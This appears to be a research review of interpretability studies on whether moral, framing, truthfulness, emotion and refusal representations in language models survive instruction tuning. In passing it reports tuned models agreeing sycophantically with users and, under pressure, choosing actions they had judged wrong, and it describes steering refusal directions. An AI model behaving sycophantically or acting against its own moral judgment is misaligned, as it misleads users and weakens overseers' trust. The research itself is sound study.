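To find out what these heads respond to, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs that involve a judgment of conduct but not a moral one. A prudential pair contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting to. Other pairs concern etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), aesthetics (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) and evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it). Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated how moral the difference within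 each pair was, from 0 to 3. The 80 moral pairs that the researchers kept averaged 2.8, and the 107 non-moral pairs averaged 0.2.

For each model, the researchers divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on the other pairs. If the heads were specifically moral, this ratio would be well above 1. Pooled over the 14 models, it was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) when it ended in "is". Both prompts began with two sentences about a sunny day and a flat tire, to make a word like "good" or "bad" a likely next word. Without those sentences, the ratio for "is morally" was 1.12, still within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the researchers had chosen in advance as too close to 1 to matter.

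The result is more convincing because the researchers had selected the heads using moral pairs, which should have favoured a higher ratio. It is less certain for any single model, because with "morally" in the prompt, the interval lay fully inside the range in only 8 of the 14 models.

Tuning didn't make the heads more specialized, either. With the word "morally", the published ratios average 0.99 for the base models and 1.00 for the tuned ones. Without it, they average 0.88 and 0.92.

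The heads also contribute to judgments that aren't about conduct. Some pairs described good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for the judgments of conduct. Their share was about a fifth smaller for descriptions of things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought.

These heads contribute to the models' verdicts. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average at every token except the first removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on the non-moral judgments. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1%. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which other researchers wrote, the selected heads accounted for 37 to 39% of the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

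The directions for moral and non-moral judgments overlap too. Liga and colleagues computed the difference between the mean vectors of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, once from moral pairs and once from the non-moral judgments. Three-quarters of the way through the network, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. A direction from the non-moral judgments also shifted moral verdicts in all 14 models. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compares ratings of morality and grammaticality and similarly finds that some models conflate different kinds of good. Within morality, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that the directions for six moral systems are distinguishable but can substitute for one another in producing a judgment.

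A direction that separates good conduct from bad may therefore survive tuning because it represents good and bad in general.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also looked for moral features with sparse autoencoders, the networks that Yu and colleagues used to break vectors into features. Each autoencoder approximates an internal vector h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + Σ_j z_j d_j

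Each d_j is a feature, z_j is its activation, and b is a constant. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as theft or politeness.

In each of 14 autoencoders, trained on seven of the models, the researchers found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral from neutral prompts. Most of them turned out to depend on the last word. In one autoencoder for Llama-3.2-1B, the average activation of these features was:

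| Content | Ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "is morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "is typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | its own neutral ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "is morally" | 0.096 |

The new pairs confirmed this. When sentences ended with "morally", descriptions of things activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as descriptions of moral conduct did. Ending with "socially" instead activated them about half as strongly as "morally" did, and opening with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect.

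Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem with features that seem to represent reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the candidates became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. Their explanation starts from the way autoencoders are trained. A common training objective penalizes the total activation:

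minimize ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a kind of text always contains the same cue word, one strong feature can represent the cue with only a small penalty. The rest of the content varies from text to text, so representing it takes many weak activations, and the penalty removes most of them.

A feature that detects the word "morally" could survive instruction tuning without revealing anything about moral knowledge, just like a probe that relies on the word "betrayed". But the feature's prominence doesn't show that the model lacks moral knowledge, because these autoencoders represent the relevant differences poorly. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reproduced the difference between the better and worse versions less accurately than assuming no difference would have.

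### Recognizing a matter as moral

The models can still distinguish moral questions from other questions of conduct. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences followed by an unfinished one, "… is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

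With the example sentences, tuning made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 88% in the base models and 87% in the tuned ones. Without them, accuracy was higher after tuning in all seven pairs, rising from 62% to 71% on average. The base models evidently had the information already, and tuning made them more likely to express it without examples.

This information reflects more than topic. The researchers wrote pairs of situations that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral situation in about 90% of these cases.

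Removing the direction that represents whether a matter is moral weakens the preference for the better act by only a few per cent, so this representation has only a small influence on the verdict. The effect was specific to moral pairs in seven of the eight models tested, and almost only when the prompt did not contain the word "morally". The exception was the base version of Llama-3.2-1B. Its tuned version did show the effect, but a single case is not enough to conclude that tuning connects this representation to the verdict.

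These experiments therefore show that general machinery for evaluation, which handles moral questions along with many others, persists through instruction tuning. The category "moral" persists too. A classifier can detect it separately, and it contributes slightly to the verdict. The moral subspace in OLMo-3 is probably closer to this category than to the evaluation machinery, because it separates moral from neutral texts whether the conduct they describe is good or bad.

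### Tuned models without their chat format

The main limitation is that the tuned models received raw text without chat markers, as in Yu and colleagues' test on Reddit comments. The results therefore describe how a tuned model completes a sentence, and the model may process the same sentence differently in a conversation.

Testing a tuned model on raw text could bias the comparison in either direction. Raw text resembles pretraining documents, so the tuned model may behave more like its base model than it would in a chat, which would make their profiles look too similar. Raw text is also unusual input for an assistant, which could lower the probability of the verdict words and exaggerate the fall in raw effects.

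The effect of removing the ten heads also depends on the form of the answer, and assistants seldom answer a moral question with the single word "wrong". When the researchers asked the models to choose between the two versions of a moral pair as option A or option B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models. In the tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing the ten heads strengthened the preference for the better act.

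Repeating the patching in the chat format, with log-odds as the score, would remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers could also copy a head's output from the base model into the tuned one on the same prompt. If the verdict stayed the same, the head's output would still be in a form that the tuned model's later layers can use.

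## Sympathetic and condemning accounts of the same act in Gemma-3-4B

Liga and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads contribute to a moral verdict before and after instruction tuning. *Decoded but Unused* reports a larger change in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave the base and tuned versions either a sympathetic or a condemning account of the same act and asked whether the act was justified. A probe could tell the two kinds of account apart in both versions, but only the tuned version's verdict depended on which account it was given. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model reads out a moral representation, not whether the representation exists. Their experiments provide convincing evidence of how the tuned model turns an account into a verdict, but much weaker evidence of what the base model lacks.

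### A hundred dilemmas, three accounts each

Half of the dilemmas come from *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese comic and animated series, and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each has an account that is sympathetic to the person who acts, one that is condemning and one that is abstract. The prompt then asks "Are these actions justified?", and the researchers score the model's next word:

score = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

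The score is the log-odds of Yes against No. The shift for a dilemma is the score after the sympathetic account minus the score after the condemning one, so a shift of 0 means both accounts led to the same score.

The researchers also compared two directions inside each model. The framing direction f at layer ℓ is the mean vector of the sympathetic prompts minus the mean vector of the condemning ones, both taken at the last token. The judgment direction is the output vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No". The alignment between them is

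ρ(ℓ) = cos(f(ℓ), u_Yes − u_No)

When ρ is positive, a push along the framing direction makes Yes more likely directly, without any work by later layers.

### The same information, a very different verdict

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a refit probe | 92% (layer 25) | 97% (layer 14) |
| Mean shift in verdict | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for the mean shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
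| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The mean shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of Yes over No by almost 200,000. Some very large shifts pull up the mean, but the median shift of 6.83 still multiplies the odds by about 900. The tuned model's average score was about −12 after the condemning accounts, −8 after the abstract ones and +0.10 after the sympathetic ones. On average, replacing a condemning account with a sympathetic one moved the model from strongly favoring No to roughly even odds of Yes and No.

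In 17 dilemmas the shift was negative, meaning the tuned model judged the act more harshly after reading the sympathetic account than after reading the condemning one. In 15 of these, the sympathetic account is a wrongdoer's own story, such as an abusive parent's or an executioner's. When those 15 are excluded, the shift was positive in 98% of the remaining 85 dilemmas.

The base model's alignment of 0.04 is close to zero. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. In the tuned model, the framing direction's alignment with unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog" peaked at 0.03 to 0.05. The paper's headline figure, an alignment 8.4 times larger after tuning, therefore means little, because the base model's alignment may be mostly noise.

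The tuned model's alignment of 0.31 is well above chance, but it isn't independent of the shift in verdict. The model computes its Yes and No logits from the same two output vectors that define the Yes-minus-No direction, so a shift of 12 logits requires a difference along that direction by the last layer. The alignment mainly adds information about where in the network this difference develops. It stays below 0.05 through layer 22, then rises steeply to its peak at layer 25 of 34.

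### From the account to the answer in the tuned model

The researchers first patched the last token's vector at layer 20 from one account into the run on the other, and measured how much of the difference in score came with it:

R = (patched score − original score) / (donor score − original score)

Copying the condemning vector into the sympathetic run gave an average R of 0.885, compared with 0.521 in the other direction. These figures cover the 83 dilemmas in which the two scores differed by at least 2 logits. With a threshold of 4 logits, they fell to 0.787 and 0.234. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the tuned model's general tendency to condemn, which a condemning vector reinforces and a sympathetic one must counteract.

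So by layer 20 the last token already holds much of the information that determines the verdict, even though the framing direction there has almost no component along Yes minus No. Later layers must convert this information into a Yes or No answer. To find the heads that do this, the researchers measured how much each head's output differed along the judgment direction between sympathetic and condemning accounts. The heads with the largest differences were in layers 23 and 24.

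They then replaced the output of each of the ten strongest heads at the last token with that head's average over all the prompts. The mean shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04, a drop of 59%. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers changed the shift by only +0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95 over ten draws. Another ten heads reduce the shift, and removing them raised it to 14.65. The researchers chose and tested the heads on the same dilemmas, which may inflate the 59% a little, but hardly enough to explain the large gap from the random heads.

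Another test removed the four main directions along which the paired accounts differ. This shrank the shift by 76% at layer 20 and by 99% at layer 25. After the researchers took out any overlap with the judgment direction, removal still shrank the shift by 82% at both layers. Removing random sets of four directions shrank it by at most 23% and 5%. Random sets are a weak comparison, though, because the four directions were chosen because they separate the accounts most. Removing them makes the two prompts more alike inside the model, however the accounts differ.

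Steering along a single direction has a much smaller effect. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier summary of the project with 40 dilemmas, reports that steering along the mean framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap in judgment. The difference that affects the verdict evidently varies between dilemmas, so the cosine, which uses only the average, simplifies it.

All these interventions were in the tuned model. The base model showed no average shift to restore or remove, so these results don't show what its heads do.

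### How moral is the pathway?

The new alignment extends beyond the words "Yes" and "No". In the tuned model, all nine pairs of evaluative words peaked at 0.07 or higher, with a mean of 0.16, compared with a mean of 0.04 for five neutral pairs. In the base model, the two means were nearly equal, at 0.04 and 0.03.

However, "right" and "wrong" reached only 0.09, and "justified" and "unjustified" only 0.07, although the question in the prompt is whether the actions were justified. The alignment is strongest for the words the tuned model is expected to answer with, so much of what tuning added could be a general way of turning a judgment into a Yes or No.

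The researchers tested the input side with 30 pairs of pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25 the alignment was only 0.022, and −0.007 when the prompt asked the moral question. They infer that the pathway needs moral content. But "Are these actions justified?" has no sensible answer after a description of the weather, so a pathway that carries tone into the answer would have no answer to affect. A fairer comparison would use a question such as "Was the meal good?" after a favourable and an unfavourable description of the same meal.

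### Was the base model answering the question?

The interval for the base model's mean shift implies that individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits, compared with 14 in the tuned model. The mean shift was about 0.06 standard deviations in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned model, so greater confidence in the tuned model can't explain the whole contrast. But the base model's score barely responds to anything in the account, as one would expect if the model isn't answering the question.

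The difference between the Yes and No logits can be computed even if the base model is likely to continue the prompt in some other way and gives each word a probability of only one in ten thousand. The difference may therefore not reflect an answer to the question, and the same doubt applies to base Mistral-7B's results on Yu and colleagues' questionnaire.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, guards against it by counting a model as engaging with the choice only when the permitted answers together receive at least half of the probability. The Gemma study doesn't report the combined probability of Yes and No. Prompt format can also distort results for tuned models. Reblitz-Richardson measured the gap between the option a model judges right and the one it chooses when acting. When the scenario included no pressure, leaving out the chat format reversed the sign of that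 gap in models trained with the Allen Institute's recipes, but not in Meta's Llama.

There is good reason to suspect that the prompt format affected the result in Gemma. Liga and colleagues did find heads that shifted the verdict in base models, because their prompts were unfinished sentences ending in "is morally", which suit a model trained to continue text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that base models don't reliably follow instructions without examples, so its prompts for those models include worked examples.

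A few-shot prompt would do the same for the Gemma dilemmas. It would begin with several short accounts, each followed by the question and an answer. The two answers would have to appear equally often, each after both sympathetic and condemning accounts. Otherwise the examples could teach the model that a sympathetic tone means Yes.

If the base model then showed a shift of several logits, that would mean it could already use the account and that tuning only made it do so without examples. If it still showed no shift but correctly answered factual questions about the same accounts in the same format, that would be strong evidence that tuning created a new connection. If it also failed the factual questions, the missing shift would not be evidence about morality in particular.

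The outcome isn't obvious from earlier work. When Liga and colleagues asked models which standard a judgment involved, five examples removed the base models' disadvantage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report mixed results with software tools in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They could read the right tool for a request from base Gemma's internal vectors, but the model wrote the call poorly, even when the prompt supplied the start of the answer. The base version of Qwen3-4B wrote good calls with or without that help. A real shortcoming in base Gemma may therefore not appear in other base models.

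### The accounts differ in more than tone

The probe in the base model may not have detected moral framing either. Its accuracy was at least 85% at every layer, including the earliest, where the last token can hold little more than a mix of the preceding words. Vocabulary and pronouns probably account for much of that accuracy. *Shingeki no Features* reports a best probe accuracy of 80% after the researchers controlled for writing style.

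Wu and colleagues ran into a similar problem. A separate text encoder given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the model's internal vectors did. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the words of the Gemma accounts would show how much the probe adds.

The two accounts in the paper's worked examples also differ in their facts. In the sympathetic account of one *Attack on Titan* dilemma, a man explains that he will kill most of the world's population because every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy who dies in the attack gives the condemning account, and he never mentions that threat.

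In the *Game of Thrones* example, the servant Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic account praises his courage, while the condemning one blames the family who used him. "These actions" refers to Hodor's actions in the first account and mainly to the family's in the second, so a reader could consistently answer Yes to one and No to the other.

Tone and familiar characters can't fully explain the tuned model's verdicts. When the researchers matched ten dilemmas for style, length and emotional vocabulary, the shift was +10.78 and positive every time. When they replaced names and places in 40 dilemmas, it was +6.19, compared with +8.96 for the originals.

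But this makes the comparison with the base model harder to interpret. The tuned model may be responding to who did what and why, while the probe in the base model relies on pronouns and emotional words. Both would separate sympathetic from condemning accounts, but they would be different representations. Because the researchers fitted the probe and the framing direction separately in each version, they can't establish that the tuned model uses the information their probe found in the base model.

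### One pair of models

The researchers repeated the behavioural test on nine other tuned models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. All of them shifted in the expected direction, by amounts ranging from +3.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to +17.75 in Qwen2.5-32B. Llama's alignment peaked at 0.25, not far below Gemma's, although its shift was less than a third as large. Knowing that a framing direction points towards Yes is therefore not enough to predict how much the verdict will move.

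These models show that sensitivity to the account is common after tuning, but not that tuning produced it, because the study doesn't include their base versions. The paper describes the Gemma pair as the only suitable public pair its authors know of, but Yu and colleagues and Liga and colleagues between them tested the base versions of five of the nine models.

### Two precedents from 2024

The idea that fine-tuning works on what is already there has a longer history. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers found 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model when they replaced the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same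 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights updated | 82% | 72% |

The original heads still accounted for most of the performance and kept their roles. Some find the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and others fetch the object. Training on arithmetic also added heads, so the mechanisms in Goat and FLoat had 175 each, including nearly all of the original ones. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, Llama-7B performed as well as those models.

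Researchers could use that last technique to test the Gemma claim directly, by copying the base model's layer-20 vectors for the two accounts of a dilemma into the tuned model. If the verdict shifted as usual, the tuned model's later layers could use the base representation unchanged, and tuning would have needed to change only the readout.

Konrad and colleagues call their result consistent with the entity-tracking study, but Llama-7B could already do that study's task two-thirds of the time, while base Gemma's verdicts apparently didn't depend on the accounts. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical tasks chosen because the base models were poor at them. During fine-tuning, the set of components involved stayed similar, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components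 did. If base Gemma can't use the accounts, this study is the closer precedent. But it counts a connection as new when the connection's estimated importance crosses a threshold, so some of the change could be weak existing connections getting stronger.

The second precedent concerns toxic language and DPO. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 medium, which alternate with the attention layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

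output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the layer's input and σ is a nonlinear function. Neuron i adds its weight vector vᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by mᵢ, its activation on this input. The researchers trained a toxicity probe and selected the 128 neurons whose vᵢ pointed most nearly in the probe's direction.

DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but every weight vector, including the toxic vᵢ, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Small changes in earlier layers shifted the inputs x, which made the toxic neurons less active. Multiplying the kᵢ of just seven of these neurons by ten brought the score back to 0.458, which makes this a clear case of reweighting.

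*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) corrected part of this explanation. The researchers set the toxic neurons' activity to its post-DPO level in four models, including GPT-2 medium, and this produced only 2.5 to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across many neurons, including some that work against toxic language. Setting four much larger groups of neurons to their post-DPO levels reproduced at least 85% of the drop in every model. Lee and colleagues' reversal had shown that the toxic neurons still worked, but not that quieting them caused most of the improvement. The vectors before and after DPO again had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

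### Later evidence on what tuning changes

Evidence from outside morality also supports a change in influence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified early attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion towards the answer. It compared base and tuned Llama-3.1-8B using a prompt adapted to the base model, which the Gemma study did not do. On a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer, the ten strongest heads had an effect of 0.051 before tuning and 0.116 afterwards. Tuning therefore more than doubled an influence that the base model already had. If the prompt had been unsuitable for the base model, this increase might have looked like a new connection.

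*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. The share of questions where the earlier answer had a negative effect rose after instruction tuning in all three matched pairs. In Mistral-7B, for example, it rose from 0 to 49%.

The effect of tuning also depends on the recipe. Reblitz-Richardson compared two assistants built on the same Llama-3.1 weights. Under pressure, Meta's version sometimes chose an action it had judged wrong, but the test did not detect this in the Tülu 3 version. These results are about behaviour, but they fit the idea that post-training determines how far a moral judgment influences what a model does.

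It is more doubtful that the representations themselves stay the same, since OLMo-3's moral subspace rotated during SFT. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that tuning also changed representations of emotion. Llama-8B's vectors grouped more clearly by emotion after tuning, while those of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma grouped less clearly.

Tuning can remove information. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models work out the unstated subject of a verb. In Qwen3-0.6B, probe accuracy fell from 94% to 83% after instruction tuning, and the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 59% to 51%. The paper stresses that use declined more than encoding. This is true relative to their starting values, but probe accuracy fell by more percentage points (11 versus 8).

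## Using a base model's probes and steering vectors on the chat model

Probes retrained on the chat model, like those in the Gemma study, can't show whether it still uses what the base model learned. A stricter test is to apply the base model's probe or steering vector to the chat model unchanged. Truthfulness directions transfer almost perfectly in this test, but refusal directions mostly don't. Researchers have hardly tested moral directions this way.

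### Few tests with moral probes

The main studies of moral representations, including those by Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson, compute new probes or vectors for each model. The cosines for OLMo-3 measure how far its moral subspace turned, but not how well the base model's direction still classifies text.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) transferred a moral vector from a model trained with reinforcement learning on moral reasoning to the version without that training, the reverse of a base-to-chat transfer. The vector captures how the training had shifted the model's internal vectors. Adding it recovered most of the training's protection against manipulative prompts, though less of it when the prompts used role-play. A single direction can evidently carry much of what such training adds, but the experiment doesn't show whether a direction from pretraining survives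 later training.

### A probe for harmful requests

The nearest substitute for a moral probe is one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes on four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5). Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models trained from the same base. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

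The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, it contrasts killing a Python process (a running program) with killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt left out of its training data.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the fixed probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate collection of 2,474 prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

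A direction can turn this far without harming the old probe because the probe's score, w · h + b, depends only on movement along w. Let Δ be the difference between the class means in the base model, and suppose that tuning adds a new component n at right angles to both Δ and w:

Δ_new = Δ + n, so w · Δ_new = w · Δ

If n is 0.58 times as long as Δ, the direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the gap between the classes along the old probe is unchanged because n adds to Δ without reducing it. By contrast, in the fixed-probe example at the start, the gap turned but stayed the same length, so the old probe lost some separation.

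The distilled models fall between these two cases. The fixed probe kept 88 to 98% of the successor's class separation, more than the 82 to 86% it would have kept if the gap had only rotated.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety, a control that the OLMo-3 study lacks. In the distilled models, these directions turned about as much as the safety direction. This makes it more plausible that the 41-degree turn of OLMo-3's moral subspace was part of a general shift. The two cases are fairly similar because OLMo-3's SFT also included a round of training for a reasoning model.

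Checkpoints of these base models trained only with reinforcement learning could not show whether a probe still works after the model changes, because they had barely changed. Their internal vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model. This fits the stability of OLMo-3's moral subspace during its last stage of training.

The probes partly detect the appearance of harm. On XSTest they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on the separate collection the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. They also flagged 29 to 42% of requests that sound harmful but are benign. A fixed probe that works on both models by detecting alarming phrasing is weaker evidence that moral representations survive tuning than one that detects wrongdoing.

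Two features of the design also make transfer easier to find. AUC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, not whether the old threshold still works. And Tsatsos gave all the models text without a chat format, which keeps the tokens identical, but the results don't show what happens in a conversation.

### Truthfulness directions carry over

Du and colleagues tested both probes and steering vectors on true and false statements. They computed each direction as the difference between the base model's mean activations on true statements and on false ones. They took the activations at the last token of each statement, at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 in Mistral-7B. Each direction came from five collections of statements, and they tested it on a sixth about a different topic, where a probe that had only learned words such as city names would have done badly.

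To measure steering on false statements, they calculated D, the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE, before and after adding the vector:

effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

If D rises from −0.8 to +0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. They used a matching formula for pushing true statements towards FALSE. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct:

| Statements tested | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering, own vector | Steering, base vector |
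|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On average, the base model's probe was right 93.2% of the time and the Instruct model's own probe 92.7%. The base model's steering vector also worked slightly better than the Instruct model's own in five of the six rows. A difference of means isn't fitted to maximize accuracy, so a direction from another model can do better than a model's own. The results were similar for the Llama model that had gone through SFT only and for Mistral-7B Instruct.

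The steering result is more informative than the probe result because a probe could succeed on information that the chat model no longer uses, while a steering vector from the base model can flip the chat model's answers only if later layers still respond to it. So post-training seems to have kept both the truthfulness direction and the components that use it.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues copied whole internal vectors between the base and tuned versions of a model, either for the subject of a statement or for other tokens. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base model. This suggests that tuning added representations of facts to those the base model already had, and that the base model's later layers can't use the new ones.

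Moral directions might not transfer as well. Little in post-training should change how a model represents the location of Paris, but developers deliberately shape how it responds to moral questions. By the reasoning above, a fixed probe could still work well if the moral subspace rotates as it did in OLMo-3, but nobody seems to have checked.

### An early test with vectors from halfway through pretraining

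An older experiment used a steering vector from an earlier point in training. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had published 360 pretraining checkpoints. They took a checkpoint from about halfway through pretraining, computed the difference between its mean activations on truthful and untruthful text, and added that vector to the activations of AmberChat, the instruction-tuned model.

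| Measure | AmberChat | With halfway vector | With AmberChat's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (score) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Toxic outputs | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Privacy test | 51% | 62% | 52% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 37% | 34% | 34% |

A vector from a half-trained model worked about as well as one from the chat model. Qian and colleagues built it from data on truthfulness, but it also lowered toxicity. So it may have changed how the model answers in general, such as how cautious it is, as well as how truthful it is.

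The base model's fairness vector raised AmberChat's score on a test of stereotypes from 0.54 to 0.58 but lowered its truthfulness score from 0.37 to 0.29. AmberChat's own fairness vector lowered truthfulness less, to 0.34. So two vectors can be equally good at their intended task but have different side effects.

AmberChat had gone through instruction tuning but not preference training. Qian and colleagues also searched for the layer and strength at which to add the vectors, so the figures show how well a vector can work after these settings are adjusted, not how well it works without adjustment.

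### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The one comparison of this kind in a leading commercial model concerns emotions, some of which, such as guilt and spite, are close to moral concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. The vector for an emotion is the model's average activity on that emotion's stories minus the average over all emotions.

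They then applied the same vectors to the model before and after post-training, at the last token before the Assistant's reply. The vectors come from the chat model, so this transfers them backward to the base model.

The base and chat models showed similar patterns of active emotions, though less so on emotionally challenging prompts. Their readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, where the base model's readings explain only about 45% of the variation in the chat model's.

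The levels shifted from expressive emotions to restrained ones:

| Rose most after post-training | Fell most after post-training |
|---|---|
| brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy, sad | playful, exuberant, spiteful, enthusiastic, obstinate |

The shifts on neutral and challenging prompts correlated at 0.90, so post-training changed the readings in much the same way whatever the user had written. A constant change in the model's internal vectors would have this effect. If training adds the same vector c to the residual stream at that token, the reading along an emotion vector v changes by

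v · (h + c) − v · h = v · c

which doesn't depend on the prompt. (Sofroniew and colleagues measured cosine similarities, for which this holds only approximately.) Such a change could reflect a calmer Assistant, or just the fact that a finished chat model treats the start of a reply differently from a base model.

The replies support the first explanation. When a user described dropping friends and family for the chatbot, the base version said it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern, while the finished version began with the concern. The shifts were also larger in later layers, where the model prepares its reply.

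The comparison assumes that the vectors represent the same emotions in both versions. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the high correlations as supporting evidence, but correlations can stay high even if the emotion directions have rotated. If every direction had rotated by 41 degrees, the reused vectors would pick up only about three-quarters of each emotion's signal in the base model. Since all the readings would shrink by the same factor, the correlation wouldn't change.

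Emotion structure does exist in at least one base model, though. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, computed new vectors for the same 171 emotions in base Gemma 2 27B. The main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. It correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Some of this correlation comes from vocabulary alone, since it was already 0.48 in Gemma's word embeddings, before any layer processes the context.

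Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the base and post-trained versions of Claude to choose between pairs of activities. The two versions' preferences were highly correlated. They differed most on the activities with the clearest moral content, as the post-trained model had a consistently weaker preference for misaligned and unsafe activities than the base model did.

### Refusal has a different origin

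Refusal is a useful contrast. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average vector for harmful ones. They added this direction while the model read other harmless requests and counted how often it refused. If a base model's direction had survived post-training, it should have caused about as many refusals as the chat model's own direction.

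| Chat model | Refusals, no vector | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, tuned | 3% | 68% | 27% |

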